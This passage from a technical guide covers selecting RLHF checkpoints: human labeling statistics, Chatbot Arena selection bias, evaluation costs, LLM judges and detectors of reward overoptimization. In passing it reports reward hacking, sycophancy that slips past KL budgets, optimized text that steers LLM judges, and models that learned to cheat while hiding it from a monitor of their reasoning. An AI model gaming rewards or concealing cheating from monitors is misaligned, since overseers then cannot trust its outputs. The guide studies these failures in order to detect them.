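Checkpoints from the same run may be harder to judge than these averages suggest. When both summaries came from the larger RLHF policy, labelers agreed only 60.4% of the time, with a standard error of 5.9 points. At that rate, the same calculation gives almost 3,800 single labels. Researchers could raise their agreement to about 95% by discussing comparisons. Discussion would be far too slow for thousands of pairs, but it could help settle a close choice between the leading checkpoints. No number of labels will average out errors that labelers share, such as a common liking for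 confident answers.

A developer can also lose precision by relying on a few people. Five contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons. A thousand judgments from one labeler with unusual tastes measure those tastes precisely but provide little information about anyone else's. Giving each labeler an even mix of checkpoints at least prevents one person's taste from affecting some checkpoints more than others. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement throughout the project and show labelers where they differed.

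### Adjusting for length and checking for drift

Later checkpoints often write longer answers, and judges may prefer them partly for that reason. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two effects with a logistic regression, which predicts the labeler's choice from the models' identities and the lengths of their summaries. In symbols, the model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ log(length of A / length of B) )

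where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, σ is the logistic function used in the reward-model loss, and γ measures how strongly labelers favor length. The regression estimates all of these from the comparisons. Setting the length ratio to 1 makes the logarithm zero, and the remaining formula predicts the win rate for answers of equal length.

For example, if γ is 1, a checkpoint might win 65% of its comparisons with answers that are all 20% longer than the baseline's. The logistic function gives 65% when its input is 0.62, and length contributes log 1.2, or 0.18, of that input. Subtracting this leaves 0.44, which gives a length-adjusted win rate of about 61%.

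In the summarization project, this adjustment lowered the RLHF models' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of the larger model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

The adjustment requires the models' answers to overlap in length. The team had kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly to ensure this overlap, because its RLHF models tended to write close to the limit. If a late checkpoint's answers are all twice as long as the baseline's, the regression has no equal-length comparisons to fit and must extrapolate.

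It's also not obvious that win rates should be adjusted for length. A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post, and the adjustment removes that advantage. If the raw win rate keeps rising with KL divergence after the adjusted one has leveled off, later checkpoints are winning more often mainly because their summaries are longer. The developer then has to decide whether users want the extra text.

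Labelers' standards can also change over time, as they gain experience or as new people join. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised baseline's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches. Both sets of summaries stayed the same, so a shift in how often labelers preferred one to the other would have suggested that the labelers had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

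How well this check detects drift depends on the number of repeated comparisons. With 200 in each of two batches, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 14 percentage points, but needs almost 1,600 per batch to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point shift. The smaller check will miss drift as large as the differences between good checkpoints. Judging all the checkpoints in one mixed batch is better protection, because any drift then affects them alike. Repeated comparisons are still useful for linking batches collected weeks apart, for example when a developer resumes a run and wants to add new checkpoints to the old plot.

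### The winner's inflated score

A simple formula gives the size of the bias that arises when a developer keeps the best of several noisy results. For k equally good checkpoints, each with n judgments and a true win rate near 50%, the winner's apparent advantage averages

E_k × 0.5 / √n

where E_k is the expected highest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight checkpoints, E_k is about 1.42. With 400 judgments each, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the winner looks about 3.6 points better than it is. Adding candidates increases the bias only slowly, since E_k is 2.0 for 27 candidates and 2.25 for 50. Quadrupling the number of judgments halves it.

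An ordinary significance test doesn't guard against this. If none of the eight checkpoints is better than the baseline, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one will appear significantly better at the usual threshold.

When the checkpoints do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true win rates and the noise each have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, typically about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. A developer can't tell from the same data how much of a particular lead is real, so step 7 uses fresh judgments.

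Developers' publication of the winning score itself has led to a dispute over Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million comparisons on the site and found that some developers had tested many private variants of a model there and could choose to publish only the best one's score. Meta alone had tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

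To test for luck directly, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about plus or minus 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily have arisen by chance, yet it would have moved the model up four places without any improvement. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though their uncertainty ranges still overlapped.

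The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many variants. They put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the result depended entirely on how much variation the simulation assumed. It added in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation did not use the site's scoring method. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

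The formula above supports Arena on the narrow question of how much luck raises the winning score. With 50 identical models and 3,000 votes each, it gives a bias of about 14 Elo points. With 400 votes each, the bias would be about 39. Singh and colleagues instead simulated variants of differing quality, so part of the gain they found came from picking a model that really was better. Arena is right that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of human votes. But the winning score is still too high until new votes replace the old ones, and a competitor that submitted only one model doesn't get this advantage.

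Arena's remedy is essentially step 7. If a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, Arena planned to mark the chosen model's score as provisional until it had collected another 2,000 votes. A developer who selects among checkpoints privately can apply the same rule with far fewer judgments, since 800 are enough to bring the standard error of the final win rate below 2 percentage points.

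### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

New judgments on the same prompts remove only part of the bias, because some prompts happen to suit a particular checkpoint and it will do well on them again no matter who judges. Suppose a checkpoint's chance of winning has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, and each prompt receives one judgment. The choice of prompts then accounts for 16% of the variance in the results, and the individual judgments account for the rest. The highest-scoring of eight equally good checkpoints is overrated by 3.6 points, and about 0.6 points of that would remain after a second round of judging on the same prompts.

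That is harmless once, but a project may use the same set to choose a learning rate, then a KL penalty, then a data mixture and then a checkpoint, each time keeping the candidate that happened to suit those prompts. If the small gains added up over ten such choices, the final model would look about 6 points better on these prompts than on new ones. The gap grows faster when researchers read the failures on these prompts and adjust the training data to fix them. A sensible precaution is to record every decision each prompt was used for and to retire prompts after a few rounds.

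A held-out set is no longer held out once its judgments are used for training. Nakano and colleagues trained on many of the comparisons they made while tuning WebGPT, but kept 5,500 of their roughly 21,500 comparisons for evaluation only. They also used separate sets of questions for supervised training, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

A developer can still use each label twice, first to choose a checkpoint and then to train the next reward model. Afterward, the developer should remove the labeled prompts from the selection set.

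Training on prompts that only resemble those in the evaluation can still raise a score. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures containing different shares of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result is still a reason for developers to draw selection prompts from the requests they expect from users and to avoid unknowingly training on large amounts of data similar to those prompts.

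### What a selection round costs

The price of a judgment depends mainly on how long it takes to read two answers. The blog post *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives a price of under a third of a cent for a label from a language model, about a twentieth of the price on a crowd platform. That implies a crowd price of up to 7 cents. At a wage of $15 an hour, 7 cents buys 17 seconds of work, which might be enough to label a single sentence but not to compare two long answers.

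Experts cost much more. Sacra's market analysis, *Free user votes replace paid raters*, lists $50 to $100 an hour for doctors, lawyers and PhDs supplied to AI developers by the recruiting company Mercor. Both sources are secondary, so their figures indicate the scale of the cost and are not supplier quotes.

Reading times are better documented. WebGPT comparisons took about 10 minutes each. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeler hours, and they released about 65,000 comparisons, which implies roughly 2 minutes or more for each. In *JudgmentBench*, experienced lawyers evaluated answers deliberately created at three levels of quality. They took less than half as long to compare two answers as to score answers against a detailed rubric, and their comparisons recovered the intended order of quality much better. However, the differences between these answers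 may have been easier to see than those between checkpoints.

A full round with eight checkpoints might use 400 judgments per checkpoint and another 800 to measure the winner again, for a total of 4,000. The table below assumes $20 an hour for trained contractors and excludes suppliers' fees.

| Type of judgment | Time per judgment | Total labor | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, trained contractors | 2 minutes | 133 hours | $2,700 |
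| Long answers with sources, trained contractors | 10 minutes | 667 hours | $13,300 |
| Long answers, experts at $50–100 an hour | 10 minutes | 667 hours | $33,300–66,700 |

For short summaries, a selection round costs little compared with training. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the 320 GPU-days used to train the larger summarization policy would cost about $15,400, and a selection round would have added less than a fifth of that. For long answers in a specialist field, human evaluation could cost several times as much as a training run of that size.

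New labelers add to the cost. The WebGPT team gave applicants a paid trial of a few hours. It also labeled about 100 comparisons itself and had every labeler complete them, to check their agreement. At 10 minutes per comparison, this check takes almost 17 hours per person, or 333 hours for a team of 20, which is half the labor of the selection round. Because the cost recurs with each new labeler, it is lower per round when the same labelers stay for many rounds.

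Twenty people who each work six hours a day can complete the 4,000 short judgments in a little over one day and the long ones in five or six days. Recruitment, training and quality checks take additional time. For a run as short as Llama 2-Chat's, results for long answers would arrive only after training had finished.

Pausing a run to wait for judges is rarely sensible, because the processors must sit idle or be given to another job. If the run is short, the developer can have the saved checkpoints judged after it ends. If it lasts weeks, the developer can have each checkpoint judged as it appears and stop after two or three successive declines, though the policy will have trained for several more days by the time of that decision. The final measurement on fresh prompts need only delay the release.

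A developer can avoid paying judges by using volunteers. Arena's visitors judge models because they want to try them, and they supply their own prompts. But the developer gives up control over the prompts and the instructions, and has to show unreleased models to the public.

### Spending fewer judgments

Judging every checkpoint the same number of times wastes effort on those that have clearly lost. In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar (2022) tested dueling bandits, methods that choose the next pair of systems to compare based on the results so far and gradually concentrate on the strongest candidates. Across 13 datasets from five language tasks, these methods found the best system with 80% fewer human judgments than comparing every pair equally often. Combining human judgments with automatic metrics cut the remaining human judgments by another 89%.

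A developer choosing a checkpoint can expect to save less. The 80% saving is relative to comparing every pair of systems, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Comparing each checkpoint with a common baseline already avoids most of those comparisons. The further 89% saving depends on an automatic metric that helps to predict human choices, and a metric may not help with heavily optimized policies.

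A simpler method captures part of the gain. The team collects 100 judgments on each of eight checkpoints and drops the worst four. It then collects another 200 on each of the remaining four, drops the worst two, and collects another 400 on each of the last two. This takes 2,400 judgments, compared with 3,200 if every checkpoint got 400, and each finalist ends up with 700. The best checkpoint may be eliminated in the first round by chance, but this is likely only if others are nearly as good. The drawback is time, because each round has to wait for the previous one.

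Developers can also get by with fewer judgments, without adding rounds, by fitting a smooth curve to the win rates across the run. Quality usually changes smoothly with distance from the starting model, so each checkpoint's result is also evidence about its neighbors. Fitting a three-parameter curve to eight equally precise win rates cuts their average variance to three eighths of its original value, which makes 400 judgments per checkpoint as informative as about 1,070. A smooth curve will hide a sudden collapse, however, so it's worth checking that no single point lies far from it.

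Lee shows that choosing prompts selectively can't save many labels when every kind of prompt is similarly informative about which model is better, as most were in the Chatbot Arena data. In that case, allocating judgments in proportion to how common each kind of prompt is does as well as any other scheme, up to a constant factor. A pilot round to find the most informative kinds of prompts is useful only if a few of them account for most of the difference between the models.

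Recent work on selecting individual prompts is more encouraging. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) describes a method for picking the prompts whose labels should reveal most about which of several models is best. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) extends the problem to prompts that arrive one at a time. Both papers are about choosing among different language models, which tend to differ more than checkpoints from one run.

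If a checkpoint and the baseline give the same answer to a prompt, the developer can record a tie and save the human judgment for another prompt. Identical answers may be common for checkpoints close to the starting model. Any further selection of prompts changes what the win rate means. Developers can rank checkpoints with fewer judgments by choosing prompts on which the models differ, but the resulting win rates will exaggerate how much users would notice the difference, so the final measurement should use an ordinary sample of prompts.

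## Cheaper signals used in place of human judges

Automatic signals can further reduce the need for human judgments, but a developer who uses one to decide when to stop a run assumes that it will start to fall at about the same point as human preference. This assumption is safer when the signal is independent of the score the policy trains on, and when someone has compared it with human judgments at similar distances from the starting model.

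### A reward model trained on separate comparisons

A developer trains a validation reward model on human comparisons that were not used to train the training reward model. The validation model scores the policy's answers to held-out prompts, and the developer stops RLHF when this score levels off or falls while the training reward model's score keeps rising.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used one to predict how much people would prefer best-of-n answers. The obvious method is to sample n answers, pick the one with the highest training score, record its validation score and repeat many times for each n. That wastes most of the samples. Instead, the team sampled N answers to each question once and sorted them by training score, from the lowest, S₁, to the highest, S_N. The estimate for any n up to N is then

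Σ [ C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) ] × R_val(Sᵢ), summed from i = n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and R_val is the validation score. If someone draws n of the N answers at random, Sᵢ has the highest training score only when it is drawn and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The fraction is the probability of that, so the sum is the winner's average validation score over every possible draw.

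Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest training score, have validation scores of 0.2, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.8. The best-of-n estimate is 0.65 for n = 1, 0.85 for n = 2, 0.88 for n = 3 and 0.80 for n = 4. It falls at n = 4 because the answer with the highest training score has only the second-highest validation score. Averaging the estimates over many questions shows where a larger n stops helping.

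The estimate predicted human preferences well for the 175-billion-parameter model up to n = 64. The team then used validation scores to measure effects too small to detect in an affordable human study. For example, doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 53%. Detecting an effect of that size with human judges would take about 1,900 comparisons.

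Nakano and colleagues did not claim that validation scores predict human preferences for policies trained with reinforcement learning. Even for best-of-n, they expected the estimate to become too optimistic at large n, because selection would eventually favor answers that the validation model also overrates. Labelers' shared biases also affect both halves of a split dataset, so a second reward model trained on data from a different source, like the one Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, is a better check.

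### A KL budget from an earlier run

The training program already computes the log-probabilities needed to estimate KL divergence, so applying a KL budget takes almost no extra computation. The developer has people compare checkpoints from one run, notes the divergence of the best one, and stops later runs at that divergence.

WebGPT's two smaller models had budgets of this kind, so the human evidence covered only the largest model. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve gives some support for reusing a budget, since stopping at half or double the ideal divergence loses less than a tenth of the possible gain. But this helps only if the new run's ideal divergence is reasonably close to the old one's.

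KL divergence also measures how much a policy has changed without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on the divergence. For example, suppose the starting model opens 20% of its answers with flattery and the policy opens all of them that way, with nothing else changed. The divergence is log 5, or 1.6 nats, well within WebGPT's largest budget of about 12. If the policy instead always ended with a useful list of sources, which the starting model did once in a thousand answers, the divergence would be 6.9 nats.

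If answers to a new task are twice as long, the same change per token uses up the budget twice as fast. Developers should therefore repeat the human comparison when they change the reward model, the training algorithm or the kind of prompt, and use the old budget only to decide which checkpoints to test first.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives a prompt, two answers and instructions, and returns the answer it rates as better. The developer uses the judge to compare each checkpoint with a fixed opponent, and stops training or returns to an earlier checkpoint when the win rate falls.

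Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the starting models' throughout training. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders because language models can favor an answer for its position. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, the win rate fell markedly late in training. A KL penalty prevented much of the decline but limited the improvement.

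The experiment shows that an LLM judge can detect a peak that the reward-model score misses. The team relied on earlier studies for evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people, so the experiment doesn't show that people's preferences would have peaked at the same point.

Agreement rates are hard to interpret because human labels are noisy. OpenAI's summarization labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, so a judge that agrees with 75% of their labels could be better than a typical labeler.

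An LLM judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still pick the wrong checkpoint. Suppose people prefer an early checkpoint to the baseline 60% of the time and a late one 50% of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 80% of the comparisons for each checkpoint. If its errors on the early checkpoint favor each side equally, the win rate it gives that checkpoint is also 60%. If its errors on the late checkpoint all favor that checkpoint's longer answers, the win rate rises to 70%, and the judge picks the late checkpoint. Developers should therefore measure which side the judge's errors favor at each checkpoint, especially late in a run.

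Training can move a model's answers outside the range where an automatic judge has been tested. The WebGPT paper gives an example from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. It scored GPT-3 with the test's automatic metric, which closely tracked human evaluation of answers from GPT-3 models. WebGPT's answers lay outside the metric's training range, so paid human judges scored them instead. Llama 2-Chat may be another example, since its lead over ChatGPT was smaller with human judges than with GPT-4 as the judge, although the prompts also differed.

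An LLM judge is also a poor independent check if the same model labeled the comparisons used to train the reward model. Wang and colleagues explain that a reward learned from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots and linguistic biases, and that the policy can learn to exploit them. The judge would then favor the resulting answers at evaluation too. Using a different model for evaluation reduces this overlap, but both models may still favor long or confident answers.

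LLM judges can also be deliberately manipulated. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which optimized text in an answer steered a judge toward the attacker's choice. If a policy never trains on the judge's verdicts, training does not directly reward it for learning such tricks, which is another reason to keep the judge out of the reward.

### Detectors inside the reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before calculating the score. The representation can reveal that an answer is unusual even when the score looks normal. Miao and colleagues used this idea to build a detector with a reward model called InfoRM.

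They trained InfoRM with an added penalty on information that doesn't help to predict human preferences. The detector then compares the policy's representations with those of the starting model:

1. It collects answers from both models and extracts their representations from InfoRM.
2. It calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the starting model's representations, which describe their center and spread.
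3. For each of the policy's answers, with representation s, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
4. It converts d² into the probability that an answer from the starting model would lie at least that far out, assuming a normal distribution, and flags the answer if that probability is below 1%.

The share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

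This distance accounts for the normal spread of each feature. Suppose a representation has two independent features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the starting model's answers. A shift of 0.5 in the more variable feature gives d² = 0.25, and 88% of the starting model's answers have a d² at least that large. The same shift in the less variable feature gives d² = 25, which fewer than one in 100,000 of those answers would reach.

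If the normal approximation holds, about 1% of the starting model's answers will be flagged. With 1,000 answers, chance moves that share by about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 5% would stand out. In Miao and colleagues' runs, MOP stayed low early in training and rose sharply as outliers appeared. They propose using this rise as a signal to stop a run early.

Tests on four language models and fifteen datasets supported the detector's central assumption. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking consistently lay far from the starting model's distribution, while normal answers stayed close to it. But GPT-4 checked for known faults, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the tests can't establish that the detector would catch a new kind of fault, or that MOP rises at the point when people stop preferring the policy.

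The method also requires InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Held-out accuracy barely reflected this difference. With Llama 2 7B, both kinds of reward model predicted about 74% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons correctly.

Miao and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance as a training penalty. Policies trained with this penalty had low MOP, as expected, but MOP is no longer an independent check on a policy that was trained to keep the distance small. GPT-4's judgments give some separate evidence that the penalty helped. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, Llama 2 7B trained with the penalty won 39% of comparisons against the version trained without it, lost 16%, and tied the rest.

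Wang and colleagues warn more generally that monitoring metrics come under optimization pressure, whether developers use them to stop training or add them to the loss. The pressure is much weaker when a metric is used only for stopping. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints favors errors in the metric only once, while a penalty in the loss can push every update toward them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded models for passing a monitor of their written reasoning, and the models learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning.

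Their survey describes other detectors. Evaluator Stress Tests change the formatting of the policy's answers or damage their meaning, then compare how much each kind of change affects the reward-model score. A checkpoint is suspect if its gains depend mainly on formatting. Another method tracks the size of the activations in the policy's final layer, which drops as the policy's answers depend less on the prompt and more on a template. This method needs no second model and little extra computation.

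### Stopping after repeated declines

Developers still need a rule for deciding when to stop training based on a series of noisy scores. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run after k consecutive declines in its evaluation score (k = 2 by default) and keeping the best checkpoint. The count resets whenever the score does not fall. The score can come from a benchmark or from win rates on held-out prompts.

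The rule is meant for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. It stops jobs that are declining and passes their processors to the platform's usual scheduler. An earlier version only lowered these jobs' priority, but they stayed in the queue, and the average completion time was more than twice as long as with a standard scheduler.

The results come from a simulator. In the main test, 200 jobs shared 64 processors, and 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. About 60% of those runs were programmed to overoptimize, so their quality peaked 55–75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. The other RLHF runs improved until the end. The simulator added random noise to the scores and evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of its planned length.

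| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| 65% of planned length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped. The fixed-length rule saved the most compute because it stopped every RLHF run, including the healthy ones. Training loss was a poor signal because it leveled off at about the same point in healthy and overoptimizing runs.

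Zhang and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stopped. By that description, a rule that stops every RLHF run would score 100%, but they report 64.5%. Their figures do fit if the rate also counts the other fine-tuning jobs, which didn't overoptimize and which these rules rarely or never stopped. In that case, the rate for two declines among healthy RLHF runs alone is about 2.3%, which is still low.

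Compared with the same scheduler without early stopping, the rule cut average completion time by 9.4% and reduced the share of compute spent on runs past their peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. The remaining waste comes largely from waiting for a second decline. With evaluations every 15%, a run that peaks at 55% can't show two real declines before the 75% mark. Evaluating every 5% saved 24.1% of planned compute, while evaluating every 30% saved only 0.7%. The results also depended on k. About 91 jobs were overoptimizing, and the rule stopped 127 jobs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and only 2 with k = 4.

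The rule needs reasonably precise scores. For a human win rate near 50%, the simulator's noise levels correspond roughly to the numbers of judgments in the last column below.

| Standard deviation of noise | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Human judgments per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2,500 |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% | 280 |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% | 100 |
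| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% | 40 |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% | 17 |

These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on a drop of 10 to 30 percentage points after the peak. A real decline may be much smaller, in which case the same noise would hide it. Precision also depends on how common overoptimization is, and fell to 89.1% when only 20% of RLHF runs overoptimized.

The healthy runs in the simulator also kept improving, whereas real runs may level off. If true quality is constant and the noise is independent, three successive scores will each be lower than the last one time in six. Over six evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is about 52%, however small the noise. Stopping a run that has leveled off sacrifices little quality, but two small declines in a row don't prove overoptimization. Requiring the total drop to exceed a margin based on the noise would prevent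 many of these false alarms.

The simulator also assumes that evaluation scores equal true quality plus random noise. If an LLM judge increasingly favors the policy's worst habits, its scores may never decline, in which case the rule won't stop the run. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is replaying the rule on real training records. Until that is done, the 98% precision measures how well the rule detects the pattern built into the simulator.

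### A stopping rule with a guarantee

If developers knew how far the reward model could differ from what people want, they could stop training before the model's true quality declined, without evaluating checkpoints. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives such a stopping rule for problems with a limited number of situations and actions.

A vector η describes a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a vector R of the same length, and the policy's expected reward is the dot product η · R. The angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward, calculated after removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect, measures how much they disagree. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 90° they are unrelated.

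The developer supplies an upper limit for θ and stops at the first step where

gain in proxy reward / distance moved by η < sin θ × ‖R₁‖

Here ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, which is also the fastest possible gain per unit of distance. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, but its formal statement of the rule is correct.)

A step at an angle φ to the proxy reward R₁ raises it at the rate ‖R₁‖ cos φ. The true reward could lie up to θ from the proxy on the side away from the step, at an angle of up to φ + θ to the step. If φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ, the step could lower the true reward, so the developer stops. With θ at 30°, the developer stops when the proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum rate, and with θ at 60°, at less than 87%.

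Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is the best stopping point for the worst true reward within the limit if the rate of gain falls steadily during training. If the rate doesn't fall steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents a decline. But if the developer sets θ too low, the policy can end up as overoptimized as one trained without the rule.

They tested the rule on small simulated problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. It prevented a decline in every case, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. Without the rule, a decline occurred in only 19.3% of the experiments. In the others, training to the end gave the best policy on the path, so stopping early could not improve the result.

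Gans's three-answer example shows how cautious the rule can be. The answers had acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Once each list's average is subtracted, the two vectors are at exactly 90°, so the rule would not allow any training, even though moderate optimization improved the average answer. The angle gives equal weight to all three answers, although the starting model wrote the misleading one only 2% of the time.

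The rule is also hard to apply to language models in practice. Nobody can list how often a model would write every possible text, and estimates from samples may take a lot of computation and be noisy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgments could help to estimate θ, but that would bring back some of the human evaluation the rule avoids. Developers can still borrow the idea by plotting the reward-model score against √KL. If the score rises more and more slowly as √KL grows, errors in the reward model could more easily account for the remaining gains, though the plot comes with no guarantee.

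### Correcting LLM judgments with a small human sample

Developers can combine a few human judgments with many from an LLM judge by using the human judgments to measure the LLM judge's error and subtract it. Statisticians call the general technique control variates, and a version designed for machine-learning predictions is called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose people judge a random sample of n comparisons, the LLM judge also labels those, and it labels N further comparisons of the same kind. The estimated human win rate is

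H̄ₙ + λ ( L̄_N − L̄ₙ )

where H̄ₙ is the win rate according to people, L̄ₙ is the judge's win rate on the same comparisons, and L̄_N is its win rate on the additional ones. A constant bias in the judge cancels out, because it affects both L̄ₙ and L̄_N. What remains indicates whether the human sample happened to contain unusually easy or hard comparisons for the checkpoint.

The weight λ determines how much to trust that correction. Its best value is the covariance between human and LLM judgments, divided by the variance of the LLM judgments and multiplied by N/(n + N). The variance of the estimate is then

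(variance with human labels alone) × [ 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N) ]

where ρ is the correlation between human and LLM judgments of the same comparison.

For example, suppose people prefer a checkpoint in 54% of 400 comparisons. The LLM judge prefers it in 62% of the same comparisons and agrees with people on 80% of them. In 4,000 other comparisons, the judge prefers it 65% of the time. The correlation between human and LLM judgments is 0.6 and the best λ is 0.56, so the corrected win rate is 54 + 0.56 × (65 − 62), or 55.7%. Its standard error is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 595 human labels, 195 more than the developer used.

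The 4,400 LLM judgments would cost about $15 at a third of a cent each, although long answers would cost more. The 195 human labels would cost $130 in wages at $20 an hour if each took 2 minutes, and $650 if each took 10. The method would reduce the human judgments needed for a round with eight checkpoints from 3,200 to about 2,150.

The saving depends heavily on how often the judge agrees with people. When the judge's and people's verdicts both give win rates near 50%, the correlation between them is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

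| Agreement with human labels | Correlation | Labels saved, 10 LLM judgments per human one | Labels saved, unlimited LLM judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 4% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 15% | 16% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 33% | 36% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 58% | 64% |

The basic form of prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1, which can increase the number of human labels needed. At 70% agreement and ten LLM judgments per human one, it needs 30% more human labels than using no LLM judge. Estimating λ from the data avoids this, but the estimate is unreliable when the human sample is only a few dozen comparisons.

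Noise in human labels limits how many labels even a perfect judge can save. Labelers in OpenAI's summarization project agreed 72% of the time. At that rate, and assuming random errors, a judge that always identified the better summary would save at most 44% of the labels. The limit falls to 21% for pairs of summaries from the larger RLHF policy, on which labelers agreed less often. A judge only as good as another labeler would save about 4% on those pairs. The method therefore helps least with close comparisons, which need the most labels.

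The judge also saves few labels when it almost always picks the same side. Suppose it picks a late checkpoint over the baseline 97% of the time, and people do so 55% of the time. Even if its choices correlated with theirs as strongly as those rates allow, the judge would save less than 4% of the labels. This could happen if a heavily optimized policy made nearly all its answers long and confident.

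The correction is valid only for the kind of comparisons that people judged. If the automated judge overrates an early checkpoint by 3 percentage points and a late one by 12, applying the early correction to both leaves the late one 9 points too high. The developer therefore needs human judgments on a random sample of comparisons from every checkpoint it is seriously considering. Sending people only the comparisons on which the automated judge is uncertain would also bias the estimate, unless the developer reweights the results to match the full set.

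## When human judges choose the wrong checkpoint

A developer who corrects an LLM judge with a human sample assumes the human verdicts are correct. A larger sample averages out random disagreement among labelers, but not a preference that most of them share, such as a liking for confident answers. If the policy's answers match that preference more and more as training continues, labelers will keep choosing later checkpoints after the answers have stopped improving.

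The main argument for trusting human judges despite their errors is that the policy never trains on their evaluations, so those errors can affect only the choice among a few checkpoints.

### How strongly a choice among eight checkpoints selects

Keeping the best of eight checkpoints resembles best-of-n sampling with n = 8, for which the usual formula gives a KL divergence of log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats. RLHF training against the reward model often moves the policy 10 nats or more, and it moved WebGPT's largest policy about 12. A developer would have to choose among roughly 440,000 candidates to reach 12 nats by selection alone.

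Even 1.2 nats is an upper limit, because *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as a bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes a case in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 8 it is 0.67 nats, a little over half of what the formula gives.

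The comparison is loose, however, because the 12 nats measure how much the policy's answers to a prompt have changed, while the 1.2 nats measure how much a choice narrows down a set of whole policies. That one choice can replace every answer users will receive. PPO also uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n sampling does, so a nat of selection may have more effect than a nat of training. Eight checkpoints from one run also differ from eight independent draws because they come in order, and a bias that grows over the run always favors the later ones.

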